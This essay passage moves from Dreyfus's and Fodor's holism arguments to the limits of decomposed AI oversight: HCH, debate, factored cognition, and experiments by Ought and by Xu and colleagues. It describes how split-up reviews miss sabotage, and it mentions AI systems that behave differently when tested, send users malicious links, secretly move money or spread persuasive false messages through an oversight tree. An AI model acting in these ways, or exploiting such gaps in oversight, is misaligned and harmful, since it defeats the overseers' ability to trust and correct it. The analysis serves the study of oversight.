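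Dreyfus took another example from Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, the same Fodor who later wrote about isotropy. In a conversation about intellectual history, "He follows Marx" means that he accepts Karl Marx's ideas, not that he is walking behind Groucho. The setting also determines which facts are relevant to whether he "follows" Marx, in this case his political opinions rather than where he is walking.

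A program therefore has to recognise the setting. It could look at what people are wearing and doing, and ignore the number of insects in the room and the shape of the clouds at noon. But clothing and behaviour are relevant only because this is a social occasion, and a survey of insects would call for different features. So the program must first recognise the social occasion, and for that it needs to know which features distinguish social occasions from other human activities. This is circular, because the program needs relevant features to recognise the context that determines which features are relevant.

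Dreyfus saw only two ways for a programmer to stop this regress. Some features might have the same relevance in every situation, but nobody had found any. Or there might be an ultimate context that the program didn't need to recognise. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote early conversation programs, had proposed a tree of contexts, and on Dreyfus's reading the top of the tree would have to be our shared culture. But to write down what matters in human life as a whole, the programmer would need a particular interest to guide the choice of facts. Without one, the facts to consider would again be unlimited.

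People seem to avoid the regress by carrying their sense of the situation over from one moment to the next. Dreyfus argued that this only moves the problem back in time, because a program would still need a first context. He considered whether babies begin with fixed responses to things like smiles and learn the rest. He wrote that programming such reflexes and letting the computer learn "might be a way out", but he knew of no AI research trying it and could not see how fixed responses would become flexible. His own answer was that people's bodies, needs and culture have already put them in a situation, and they encounter facts as part of it rather than starting from neutral ones.

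The regress is a serious problem for a program that has to identify the context before it interprets each fact. Dreyfus blamed this separation of steps on the serial way digital computers worked. But Papert's equations show that a procedure can solve for several unknowns together. If a machine could do that for the facts and the context, it would not need to recognise the context first, and the regress would not start.

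### From novice to expert

By the revised edition of 1979, AI researchers were calling their programs' lack of common sense the commonsense-knowledge problem. Minsky had hoped that cataloguing ten million facts would solve it. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) recalls answering that background understanding is know-how, a skill rather than a set of beliefs. He admits that he had no argument at the time that facts and rules could not represent a skill.

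Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who worked on operations research, studied how people learn. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages of learning, which chess illustrates well. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can identify without understanding the position, such as the number and value of the pieces. An advanced beginner starts to see features that depend on the position, such as weakness on the king's side. A competent player chooses a goal and looks at the board in terms of it. A proficient player sees after a few seconds what kind of position it is, for example that White must attack on the king's side, but still has to work out how. For an expert, the right move just comes to mind.

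The Dreyfus brothers claimed that experts no longer apply the rules they began with. Edward Feigenbaum, who built programs out of rules collected from human experts, thought that people still follow such rules unconsciously. For example, someone who learned to tie shoelaces by rule would still be using that rule. Dreyfus answered that, by the same reasoning, anyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

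If the Dreyfus brothers are right, experts who explain a judgment may state rules that they stopped using years ago. A programmer who turned those rules into a checklist would get performance closer to a competent player's than to an expert's. Whether people can still score an expert's judgment in parts is a separate, empirical question.

The evidence for the model comes largely from descriptions of what expertise feels like. Papert warned against this kind of evidence in 1968, remarking that we see an unbroken blue sky although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. Likewise, an expert may feel that no rules are involved while some process in the brain is applying them. The comparison of rules to training wheels shows only that experts could have stopped using the rules. Newell and Simon put the burden of proof on their opponents, arguing that nobody had a specific rival account of how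 intelligence could work. The Dreyfus brothers suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, but Hubert later conceded that this was unconvincing. The brothers needed a working system that behaved skilfully without explicit rules.

### What later systems did to the predictions

Dreyfus's specific predictions about digital computers have done badly. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining enormous numbers of moves. Dreyfus had thought that this kind of search could not replace a player's ability to see where to look. He had also written that people would always be able to win some games against programs that discarded moves to save time. The best chess programs still discard moves, and no human player can now match them.

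AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, fits Dreyfus's ideas better. A neural network evaluates the position by its pattern and identifies promising moves, which a search then explores. This resembles the human-computer partnership that Dreyfus recommended in 1965, except that the network does the part he reserved for the human player.

Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisits the four areas that Dreyfus called stagnant and judges that neural networks outperform people in all of them except problem solving. That exception is out of date, since AI systems have now proved major open theorems. Dreyfus considered everyday language the area most clearly out of reach, but language models running on digital computers translate it, answer questions about it and easily handle the toy box and Marx examples.

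Schuering and Schmid argue in *What Can Computers Do Now?* that newer systems have come close to disproving Dreyfus but have not done so, because they imitate understanding rather than have it. Their examples of common sense include a voice assistant that reports on traffic and one that helps to book a flight. These examples are weak evidence for or against Dreyfus, because the designers of such an assistant can decide beforehand that location and live traffic matter, and so make the selection that Dreyfus thought a machine could not make.

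Dreyfus once claimed, wrongly, that digital computers could not cope with everyday language at all. By 1992 he had narrowed his claim. He wrote that attempts to produce intelligence from facts and rules had reached a dead end, but that nobody had proved them impossible. Deep Blue doesn't count against the narrower claim, since it could only play chess.

### Two readings of neural networks

Neural networks can be read as confirming Dreyfus because nobody writes down the rules they use. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt trained simple networks, called perceptrons, to sort patterns. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, recount how Minsky and Papert then attacked this work, partly to dispel what they called a "holistic" misconception. Their mathematical results applied to single-layer networks, but most researchers took them to discredit networks in general, and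 by 1970 the field had few workers and little money. It recovered in the 1980s. The units inside a larger network need not stand for any feature a person could name, so the network's judgment may not divide into the steps a programmer would have written.

Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as the working alternative that he and his brother had lacked. A designer gives a network examples of situations and suitable responses, and training adjusts its connection strengths until it produces such responses itself. In 1972 Dreyfus had already noted that a digital computer could simulate a network without using rules of reasoning. On this reading, the psychological assumption was false, and AI succeeded once researchers gave it up.

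The opposite reading starts from what Dreyfus thought should replace the rules. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he criticised even researchers who shared his dislike of symbolic models. Rodney Brooks's robots reacted directly to their surroundings, but only to fixed features, so they could not adapt when something else became relevant. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of how an animal's brain learns what a smell means for the animal. He concluded that a machine would need a body, needs and a culture much like ours before things could matter to it as they do to us. Language models respond well to context without having a body or needs.

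A defender of Dreyfus can say that language models learn from text by people who had bodies and needs. Their concerns determined what they wrote about and what they left out, and a model picks up the resulting patterns. This may well be true, and it fits the idea that human standards of relevance come from human life. But a defender who makes this argument gives up the claim that a system must live such a life to apply those standards.

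The way these models work also explains why the regress of contexts doesn't stop them. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that relies on an operation called attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each word, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that form the rows of Q, K and V. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to score how relevant the second word is to the first, then divides by the square root of d_k, the length of a key, to keep the scores manageable. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the values. Suppose that "Marx" draws on only two earlier words, "seminar" with a score of 3 and "Tuesday" with a score of 0. The weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, so "seminar"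 has nearly all the influence on how the model represents "Marx".

The network repeats this through many layers, and its representations of the words and of the setting develop together, much as the two equations determine x and y together. It never has to identify the context first. Training sets the numbers that produce the scores, so nobody has to write rules of relevance. Dreyfus was right that the separate steps caused the regress, but wrong to think that a digital computer could not avoid them.

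### Relevance without concern

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts all this as engineering but argues that the machine still lacks care. A transformer computes which words are relevant, but none of them matter to it. Shakeri takes the idea of care from Heidegger, who held that people's choices matter to them because their lives are finite. A model may assign 60% to one interpretation and 40% to another, but it has nothing at stake if it is wrong. Shakeri argues that this difference lies in the kind of thing the machine is, and that better algorithms could not remove it.

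A model's lack of care bears on whether its judgments are correct only if it affects what the model produces. Shakeri also uses the lack of care to explain failures, and those explanations can be checked. For example, Shakeri describes a medical program that cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients, and says that because the program does not care, it cannot recognise that cost was the wrong target. A simpler explanation is that its designers gave it a cost to reduce and no means of representing anything else. A language model that reads a description of the same program can readily identify what is wrong with it. Shakeri could reply that the model is not really questioning aims when it does this, but that would no longer be a claim about performance.

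Another of Shakeri's examples counts more directly against the explanation. Some image generators produce trousers with three legs, which Shakeri attributes to the machine having no world in which trousers are for wearing. According to the research that Shakeri cites, these generators assemble an image from small patches and make each patch fit its neighbours, so adjacent patches can match while the whole garment is wrong. Adding attention lets distant parts of the image affect one another, and the generator produces more coherent objects, although the results still correlate closely with the patchwork. This improvement came from access to more of the image and did not require the generator to care about trousers.

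Shakeri also discusses patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. Emotion seems to help healthy people decide when to stop considering options, which is the problem Hamlet faces in Fodor's version of the argument. Shakeri grants that a learned score can do the same for a machine, but objects that the machine then has only the function of emotion, without the mortality that underlies it in people. The function may be enough for performance. The models in Oka's test could detect that the train delays had begun to matter, even though the delays did not affect the models themselves.

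Caring about the outcome could still make a difference when nobody has asked the question. Someone with a lot of money on a race might ring the stable and learn about the goldenrod, while a model asked only to compare past results might do just that. Researchers could test this by hiding one decisive fact in a large body of material, giving the material to people with money at stake and to models with none, and counting how often each group finds the fact without a prompt. They could then vary the size of the stake and the instructions to the models to see whether concern or thoroughness made the difference. Shakeri reports no such test.

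## What the holism arguments imply for decomposed oversight

Dreyfus and Fodor asked what machines could do, so someone has to restate their arguments in terms of judges and parts before they bear on oversight. A version that draws on both goes like this:

1. The right verdict on a part may depend on any fact, or on the whole to which the part belongs.
2. Each judge sees only a limited part of the material.
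3. No rule reliably selects the material that a judge will need.
4. So some judges will lack something that their verdict depends on.
5. So some errors will escape every local check.

The 300-page safety report fits this pattern, since the judge of page 112 never saw the footnote on page 231.

The last step also assumes that judges don't notice when something is missing. A judge who answers "I can't tell from this page whether any tasks were left out" has flagged a possible omission, and someone can then look for the footnote. And although a verdict may depend on anything, the argument doesn't establish how often it depends on something outside the part being judged. If that happens in only one leaf in a million, a regulator can probably accept it.

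### Which premises concerned rule-based programs

The premise that a verdict may depend on anything comes from Duhem, Quine and Fodor. It is a claim about evidence, so it applies equally to a person, a language model and a rule-based program.

Fodor thought that judges see only a part because each computational operation responds to a few sentences at a time. In oversight, designers impose this limit by choice because people have little time. A language model can often read the whole report at once, but the limit applies again when a person has to check the model's conclusions.

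Only the premise about selection was aimed at rule-based programs. Dreyfus supported it with the regress of contexts, which arises only for a program that has to identify the context by rule. People and language models choose what to look at without following written rules. To apply to them, the premise would have to be that no available person or model chooses reliably enough, which is a question for experiments.

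Some writers would resist this narrowing. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reads Dreyfus as criticising neural networks too, and attributes models' false statements to a lack of grounding in the world. Shakeri argues that a model with nothing at stake cannot handle real ambiguity. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that disputes over whether models have human-like abilities or only match shallow patterns stem from deep disagreements about language and cognition. A regulator can count how often a model picks the wrong pages without settling any of these questions. But the dispute affects how far to trust the count, because a model that relied on shallow patterns might do well on familiar reports and badly on an unusual one.

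### What judges bring with them

A judge who sees half a page still has a great deal of background knowledge. Someone who has read many test reports will wonder whether the developer excluded any tasks whenever they see a headline rate, even if the page doesn't mention exclusions. Defenders of decomposed oversight can take this reply from Dreyfus, who thought that people escape the regress because they already understand the situation they are in. But this knowledge is general, so the judge also needs some way to ask for more information, such as what is in the footnote.

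A judge who sees less can use less of this knowledge. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two kinds of overseer in Christiano's proposal. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person with between 15 minutes and a day to read a request in ordinary language and delegate parts of it. A low-bandwidth overseer may receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This restriction is for security. A misleading argument or a blackmail threat might corrupt one overseer, who would then pass it on to the others, and people can test an overseer thoroughly only if the set of possible inputs is small enough.

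Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs (roughly 10 words of typical English) would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ (roughly 38 words) probably unsafe. With only 10⁸ inputs, someone could in principle record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. A lookup table is a list of explicit rules, so at this extreme the objections to rule-based programs apply again, even if a person is still the judge.

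In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, the researcher Wei Dai argues that translators can use their full knowledge of a language only when they see whole sentences in context. They can't write out much of this knowledge as instructions for translating fragments, because they don't know how they translate. Wei Dai thinks the same is true of understanding what a user means and what would help them, so an overseer who works on small pieces of a task would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that a request was ambiguous.

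Christiano accepted that his scheme would lose some abilities, but suggested that the system could compensate by consulting outside sources, such as human translators. Wei Dai answered that the system would face the same choice when learning from those people. If it learns in small pieces, it misses much of what they know, but if it learns in large pieces, it may corrupt them and learn from the result. The reply from background knowledge is therefore good for judges who read a few pages but weak for those who read ten words.

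### One workable split

Holism gives us reason to expect that a careless split will separate material that needs to be judged together. But a defender of decomposition needs only one good split for the question at hand, not a method that works for every question. For the safety report, the reviewer could give one judge both the headline figure and every passage about which tasks counted towards it.

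Christiano tried this on a judgment that looks thoroughly holistic, recognising what is in a picture. Two debaters argued about an image that the judge could not see. One might say that it showed a cat because it had pointy ears, then support that with a narrower claim, such as that two lines separating the left ear from the background met at 60 degrees. If the debaters still disagreed about a single pixel, the judge could look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Three informal rounds are very little evidence, but the game illustrates how a judge might settle part by part a question that people normally answer at a glance. However, the judge relied on the debaters, who could see the whole picture, to break the question into parts.

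Defenders also argue that checking work is easier to decompose than producing it, since a checker receives an argument already divided into steps. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check that the site works. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike notes that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. This partly answers the relevance problem, because the second model does the searching.

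However, confirming a bug is easier than confirming that there are none. A site can work perfectly for its visitors and still leak their passwords. A reviewer who approves a program because the second model has stopped finding bugs is trusting that the model hasn't missed any.

The reviewer can also reject any answer they can't follow. For example, although no procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop, it is easy to write a program that obviously does. A reviewer who needs a program that stops can therefore reject any unclear one and ask for another. Rejecting unclear answers doesn't catch those that seem clear but contain a flaw.

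### Wentworth's evidence from organisations

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made the most direct attack on these replies in his 2022 post *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*. Problem factorization means splitting a problem into parts that different people can handle separately. Wentworth called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and thought that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would know it could not work. He warned readers that he was giving his intuitions, not his considered view.

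In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who doesn't know the law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who knew the law would usually produce a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing at a technology startup, where a product designer who could write code did far better than a designer working with an engineer. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, found that engineering teams worked only when their members kept explaining things to one another. For centuries, people have had strong commercial reasons to solve this problem, but Wentworth sees no good general solution.

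He also cited an experiment by Ought in which people took turns working on a programming puzzle for a few minutes each and left notes for the next person. A participant told him that people spent their turns catching up and repeating work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. An observer of the experiment thought it showed little, since the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the result. The experiment also had people produce an answer, whereas oversight requires them to check one.

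An obvious objection is that large companies do things no individual could. Wentworth replied that a hundred people get more done in a month because they put in a hundred times the hours, whereas factored cognition requires that nobody does a large share of the thinking. He accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets divide up production well, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he argued that making AI safe involves a great many subproblems, most of which must themselves be split, and that the scheme fails if there is even one that people can't split without missing something crucial.

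Wentworth's conclusion is too strong as it stands. An unsplittable subproblem does no harm if it is small enough for one reviewer to assess as a whole, or if the final verdict doesn't depend on it. If it is large and important but the reviewers recognise that they can't split it, they can withhold approval. That may be a serious loss, since it could keep a useful system out of use, but it doesn't give a false assurance of safety. The conclusion does hold for subproblems that people split badly without realising it.

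Another of his arguments concerns the size of the tree. Suppose someone near the bottom ignores their task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the argument is gripping, the next person passes it up, whether or not it is true. Suppose also that the tree has a million leaves, one leaf in 10,000 produces such a message, and five people stand between each leaf and the top. A dull message that each person forwards one time in ten would reach the top once in 100,000 attempts, while a gripping one that each forwards nine times in ten would get there 59% of the time. Of the hundred messages sent, the person at the top would hear mainly the gripping ones, even though everyone in the tree was trying to help.

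A ten-word limit on inputs would block most such messages, because the argument wouldn't fit. But it would also remove most of the background that makes human judges useful, so the defender can't rely fully on both replies.

### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, though also sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth had applied intuitions about organisations to HCH without showing that they still held. Real employees have different interests and values, even when most of them consciously try to help, and they are expensive, so organisations economise on them. HCH, with its unlimited copies of one person, would have neither problem. Economists' models of why firms exist and where inefficiency comes from depend on people having conflicting interests, and most of the inefficiency would disappear if everyone in those models wanted the same thing.

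Wentworth had drawn a different lesson from the same economics. He thought the main difficulty was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a result good or bad, and he thought this was hard even among people who share a goal. As evidence, he cited startups where he had worked, whose roughly 20 people mostly weren't trying to claim undue credit but still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and that copies of a person would do the same.

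Another participant supported him with a story about a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about what was safe, then switched to charging one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that a resident took on. The residents already trusted each other to be honest, but the charge still eliminated most of the negotiation, because each person could see from it what their outing cost the others.

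Wei Dai agreed that such work could be detailed and extensive, but pointed out that the amount of work matters less when labour is free. He asked why shared aims and unlimited labour would still not be enough. In the safety report example, both judges wanted the truth and the error still got through, so this kind of failure doesn't require a conflict of interest. Unlimited labour would have helped, though. A 300-page report has 44,850 pairs of pages, and with enough copies someone could read every pair, including pages 112 and 231. If the flaw appeared only when someone read three pages together, there would be about 4.5 million combinations to check. So where a few pages decide the matter, enough labour can overcome the problem that holism raises. Holism still limits oversight where the decisive fact is outside the report or spread thinly across all of it, and someone must still combine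 all the verdicts.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, added that designers can work out one careful procedure and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depended on the procedure, proposals should focus on it and researchers should test it on people now. He also thought a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he would alone, and he would be more optimistic about a large tree if it could run experiments.

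Wentworth later traced his disagreement with Christiano to a single question, how easy it is to verify a solution. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that most of the things in his house, including his keyboard and refrigerator, have faults that make his life worse without his noticing. He doesn't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same when people delegate safety research to AI, and thinks the problem recurs at every level of HCH. One reply is that unnoticed faults in a refrigerator count against delegation only if building a better one yourself would be easier than finding them. This reply works for refrigerators, but it is less reassuring when the unnoticed fault could be that an AI system sabotages its users' work.

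### Four testable claims

Neither side can win this argument by citing companies or thought experiments alone, but researchers can separately test four narrower claims within it.

1. Nobody can reliably choose the right parts beforehand. Researchers could plant two facts in a long document that matter only in combination, then count how often the person or model who divides it up gives both to the same judge. The claim loses most of its force if judges who lack one of the facts usually ask for it.

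2. Judges get parts wrong when they see them in isolation. Two groups could judge the same leaf, one with the surrounding material and one without, on questions with known answers. The difference in accuracy measures what isolation costs.

3. Some expertise has no parts that a non-expert can check. The test is to find experts whose overall verdicts prove right, and see whether any combination of smaller judgments by other people comes close. Repeated failure would support the claim without proving it, because someone might still find a better split.

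4. Correct verdicts on the parts can produce a wrong verdict on the whole. The footnote case shows that this is possible, and so does an example of Wentworth's, in which a person confirms that every logic gate in a computer is working properly while the computer runs a malicious program. Researchers still have to measure how often it happens in real reviews, and whether whoever combines the verdicts can catch it.

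## Choosing the parts

A reviewer has to divide a safety report before knowing what is in it. Dividing by page is easy, but it gave the sabotage figure and the footnote about excluded tasks to different judges. Dividing by topic would have kept them together if the reviewer had thought of exclusions as a topic. Whether a good division exists depends on how the parts of the task affect one another.

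### Weak links between parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) used the example of a building to explain what makes a system separable. Its outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but only thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After a few days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

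Simon represented the building as a table of numbers, in which r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. This number is large if the two share a partition, small if they share a wall between rooms, and zero if they don't touch. When you list the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small value ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, while over a long one the others affect it only in aggregate, which here means through their average temperature. Simon's diagram has eight cubicles in three rooms, so after a few hours you can describe the building's temperatures with three readings, one per room, instead of eight.

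Very few imaginable systems meet this condition, but Simon thought that many real ones do. Employees mostly deal with their own department, for example, and atoms are bound more tightly within a molecule than between molecules. His "empty world hypothesis" was that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. This is compatible with Fodor's isotropy, since any fact could be relevant to a given fact even if few actually are. But Simon also wondered whether the world seems separable partly because people fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't. If so, a reviewer who has found that tasks split neatly is relying on a biased sample.

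Links that are weak on average can also include a few strong ones. Simon observed that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances. Similarly, the footnote on page 231 is strongly linked to page 4, though almost nothing else on page 231 is. A reviewer who works from an outline will tend to miss this link because, as Simon pointed out, an outline shows how the major parts relate to each other and how each part is organized internally, but not how a detail in one part relates to a detail in another.

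People can make tasks more separable by arranging their surroundings. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) lists many everyday examples. Cooks prepare different recipes on different stretches of countertop. A screwdriver doesn't stay attached to the last screw, so nobody has to plan its next use. Suppliers mix a strong-smelling gas into natural gas so a leak interrupts whatever people in the house are doing. A regulator could similarly require developers to print every exclusion beside the figure it affects. That would have prevented the error in the safety report, but such rules cover only the links the regulator has thought of.

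It also helps if someone can tell when each part is right. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar would have to try, on average, half of the 100¹⁰ combinations, or fifty billion billion. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 tries.

### Two subgoals that undo each other

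On some tasks, completing one part undoes the part before it. Sussman (1973) found a puzzle of this kind while working on HACKER, a program that got better at solving problems with practice. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The program may move only one block at a time, and has to build a stack that meets two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C".

Suppose the program starts with "A on B". C is in the way, so the program moves C to the table and then puts A on B. That completes the subgoal, but to put B on C, the program has to take A off again.

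If the program starts with "B on C", it needs only one move, since nothing is on top of either block. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A, the program has to take B off C again.

The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and put A on B. The program has to begin work on "A on B", pause to complete "B on C", and then return to "A on B". A planner that finishes one subgoal before it starts the other cannot find this solution.

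The planning researcher Tate (1974) explained that HACKER and another early planner, STRIPS, could handle only problems where a suitable order of goals avoids the interference or where the program can repair the damage afterwards, often by making the plan longer. Here the program could put A on B in two moves, then take A off, put B on C and put A back, which makes five moves instead of three. Tate proposed considering every way of interleaving the steps instead. "A on B" takes two moves and "B on C" takes one, so there are three possible orders, and only one works. Two goals of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways.

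Checking the finished stack is much easier. If one judge confirms that A is on B and another confirms that B is on C, their verdicts together show that the stack is correct. The difficulty returns when each judge checks a separate plan. Suppose a developer promises to protect privacy by deleting records of users' conversations after a day, and also to look for sabotage by searching each month's records. One judge may correctly find that the first measure would protect privacy, and another that the second would reveal sabotage, but the developer can't do both because most of the month's records would be deleted before the search.

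### The size of the interface

A task can split easily even when its answer depends on every detail. Two judges might each have half of a long document and have to decide whether the word "risk" occurs an even number of times. Adding or removing a single occurrence anywhere would change the answer. Yet each judge can count alone, and one then needs to tell the other only whether their count was odd or even, which takes one bit however long the document is. If the counts are 17 and 24, one is odd and the other even, so the total is odd.

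Suppose the same judges must now decide whether any of n possible items appears in both halves. The first judge could send a yes or no for each item, which takes n bits. No method that always gives the right answer can use fewer, as the following argument shows.

Suppose the second half contains exactly the items that the first half lacks. There are 2ⁿ such cases, one for each set of items the first half could contain, and the right answer in all of them is "nothing in common". If the judges always exchanged fewer than n bits, they would have fewer than 2ⁿ possible conversations, so two different sets, S and T, would lead to the same conversation. Now suppose the first judge has S and the second has everything that is not in T. Each judge has the same material as in one of the earlier cases and hears the same replies, so they again answer "nothing in common". The same happens if the first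 judge has T and the second has everything that is not in S. But S and T differ, so some item belongs to only one of them, and in one of these two mixed cases both judges have that item, which makes their answer wrong.

With 1,000 possible items, the counting question needs one bit and the question about shared items needs 1,000. The number of bits needed for the shared-items question remains proportional to n even if the judges can choose at random what to send and accept a small chance of error. The difficulty of splitting a task therefore depends on the size of the interface, the information that has to pass between the parts, and the number of details that matter is a poor guide to that size.

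Shared items matter in safety testing because a developer's results may be misleading if some test tasks also appeared in the system's training data. If there are 1,000 possible tasks, an assistant that finds a shared one can identify it in about ten bits, and each judge can then look for it in their half. But no single task can show that the two halves have nothing in common.

These results assume that both judges know which question they are answering together and what to send. In the safety report, the interface was only one sentence long, but the judge of page 231 didn't know that the judge of page 112 needed it. Holism would make a review infeasible if the interface were too large to pass on. When the interface is small but unknown, the reviewer instead faces the relevance problem, which a better procedure might solve.

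### The colleague who has left the meeting

People often share the right information without planning to. Steven Byrnes thinks of a person's understanding as many small routines running in parallel, each activated by situations it applies to. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac because other knowledge comes to mind when the rule might not hold. For instance, one piece comes to mind when the code contains a file path, and another when it calls a system library.

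Byrnes compares this to sitting quietly in a meeting until somebody suggests an idea that failed when you tried it last week, and then speaking up. In factored cognition, he says, you present your report and leave, so if the idea comes up later, nobody in the room knows that it has already failed. This made him cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition, though he said it might still work. His analogy doesn't depend on his theory of the brain, because any judge who has finished a subtask can no longer respond to what others discover.

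One way to repair this is to make relevance a separate subquestion. The reviewer could send the claim on page 4 to the judge of every page and ask, "Could anything here make this figure misleading?" The judge of page 231 would probably report the footnote. Checking 200 important claims against 300 pages creates 60,000 small tasks, which is too many for one reviewer but feasible for AI judges. This method still fails when no page looks suspicious by itself. The exclusions might seem harmless to a judge who hasn't read on page 90 that the system behaves differently when it suspects a test.

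Ought tried a version of this in its experiments with music reviews. One strategy was to always ask the two experts how the judge should choose between their answers, and then follow the advice. Someone who knows the whole text is well placed to answer this, but one of the experts was trying to mislead the judge, so the judge might get two different procedures and have to choose between them. Another strategy was to ask the experts how likely each answer was to be better and which aspects of it were likely to mislead. Ought thought none of its strategies was sufficient alone.

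Ought had expected participants to discover good strategies by playing the experiment as a game, but many of their strategies relied on the particular rules or on the texts being music reviews. Choosing the parts evidently took skill, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem full-time, preferably with a background in probability and logic.

A second repair is to let the judges add findings to a shared list, read each other's, and reconsider their own verdicts. The judge of page 112 would then see a note about the exclusions and could withdraw approval of the headline figure. But if 300 judges each write one finding and read everyone else's, that makes 89,700 readings, or about 249 hours' work at ten seconds each. AI judges could do this quickly, but a judge would still have to recognise that a detail is worth adding, and a shared list would also spread the gripping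 but false messages that worried Wentworth.

### Letting a model choose the parts

In 2019 Ought also tested whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could learn to split questions such as what role the actress who played Martha Alston had in *Finding Nemo*. The system broke each question into subquestions, looked up the answers on Google and combined them. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. In this example the interface between the subquestions is tiny, because the first search only has to pass on the actress's name.

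Ought also trained GPT-2 to copy how people split estimation problems. To estimate the number of cells in a frog, for example, you can divide the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. This figure may understate the model's ability, because a different split can be just as good. Ought regarded both results as weak early evidence that the approach was promising.

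GPT-5-mini chose the parts in the more recent test by Xu and colleagues. Their study covered 1,886 questions and more than 420 participants, but they tried splitting questions with only 59 participants and reported results on the 122 test questions where the model was least confident. The model divided each question into 8.86 subtasks on average and passed about a fifth of these to people. The table shows how many questions were answered correctly, using the majority answer for people working alone.

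| Type of question | Questions | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone | With the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to find online (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles and similar tasks (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
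| Deception by an AI system (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Compared with people working alone, the split raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on QuALITY, 18 on HLE and 10 on FACTS Search, and lowered it by 41.7 points on GPQA. Each difference amounts to between two and five questions, so all four are very uncertain. The GPQA comparison may also overstate how well people do alone, because the correct option always came first in that set and participants chose the first option more often there than on other multiple-choice questions.

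The gain on QuALITY is weak evidence about human judgment, because people received only 0.5% of the subtasks. GPT-5-mini did nearly all of them and got the same score as it had without the split. FACTS Search is better evidence, since people received almost half of the subtasks and the combined result beat both people alone and the model alone. FACTS Search questions typically require a chain of separate facts, and each step passes little more than a name or a date to the next.

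When the model split BIG-Bench tasks into subtasks, it sometimes left out the hard part. For logic puzzles, it created a subtask for translating each character's statement into formal logic, but none for working out which statements could be true together. GPQA questions often required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, such as interpreting a molecule's spectrum while considering its symmetry. On some of them, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked nobody for help and got the final answer wrong.

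Xu and colleagues summarise the effect on deception as no gain, but their detailed figures show a worse result, with all 17 answers wrong. Participants had to say whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious, and guessing yes or no at random would get all 17 wrong only once in about 131,000 attempts. This suggests that the final answers were nearly always "no" or did not address the question.

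The subtasks support this explanation. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split it into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and deter cats. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and confidently answered all of them itself. Xu and colleagues point out that neither split included a question about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In a third dataset, assistants defended false claims. The model did check the claim, but it asked people about sources and alternative motives, not whether the assistant was deceptive.

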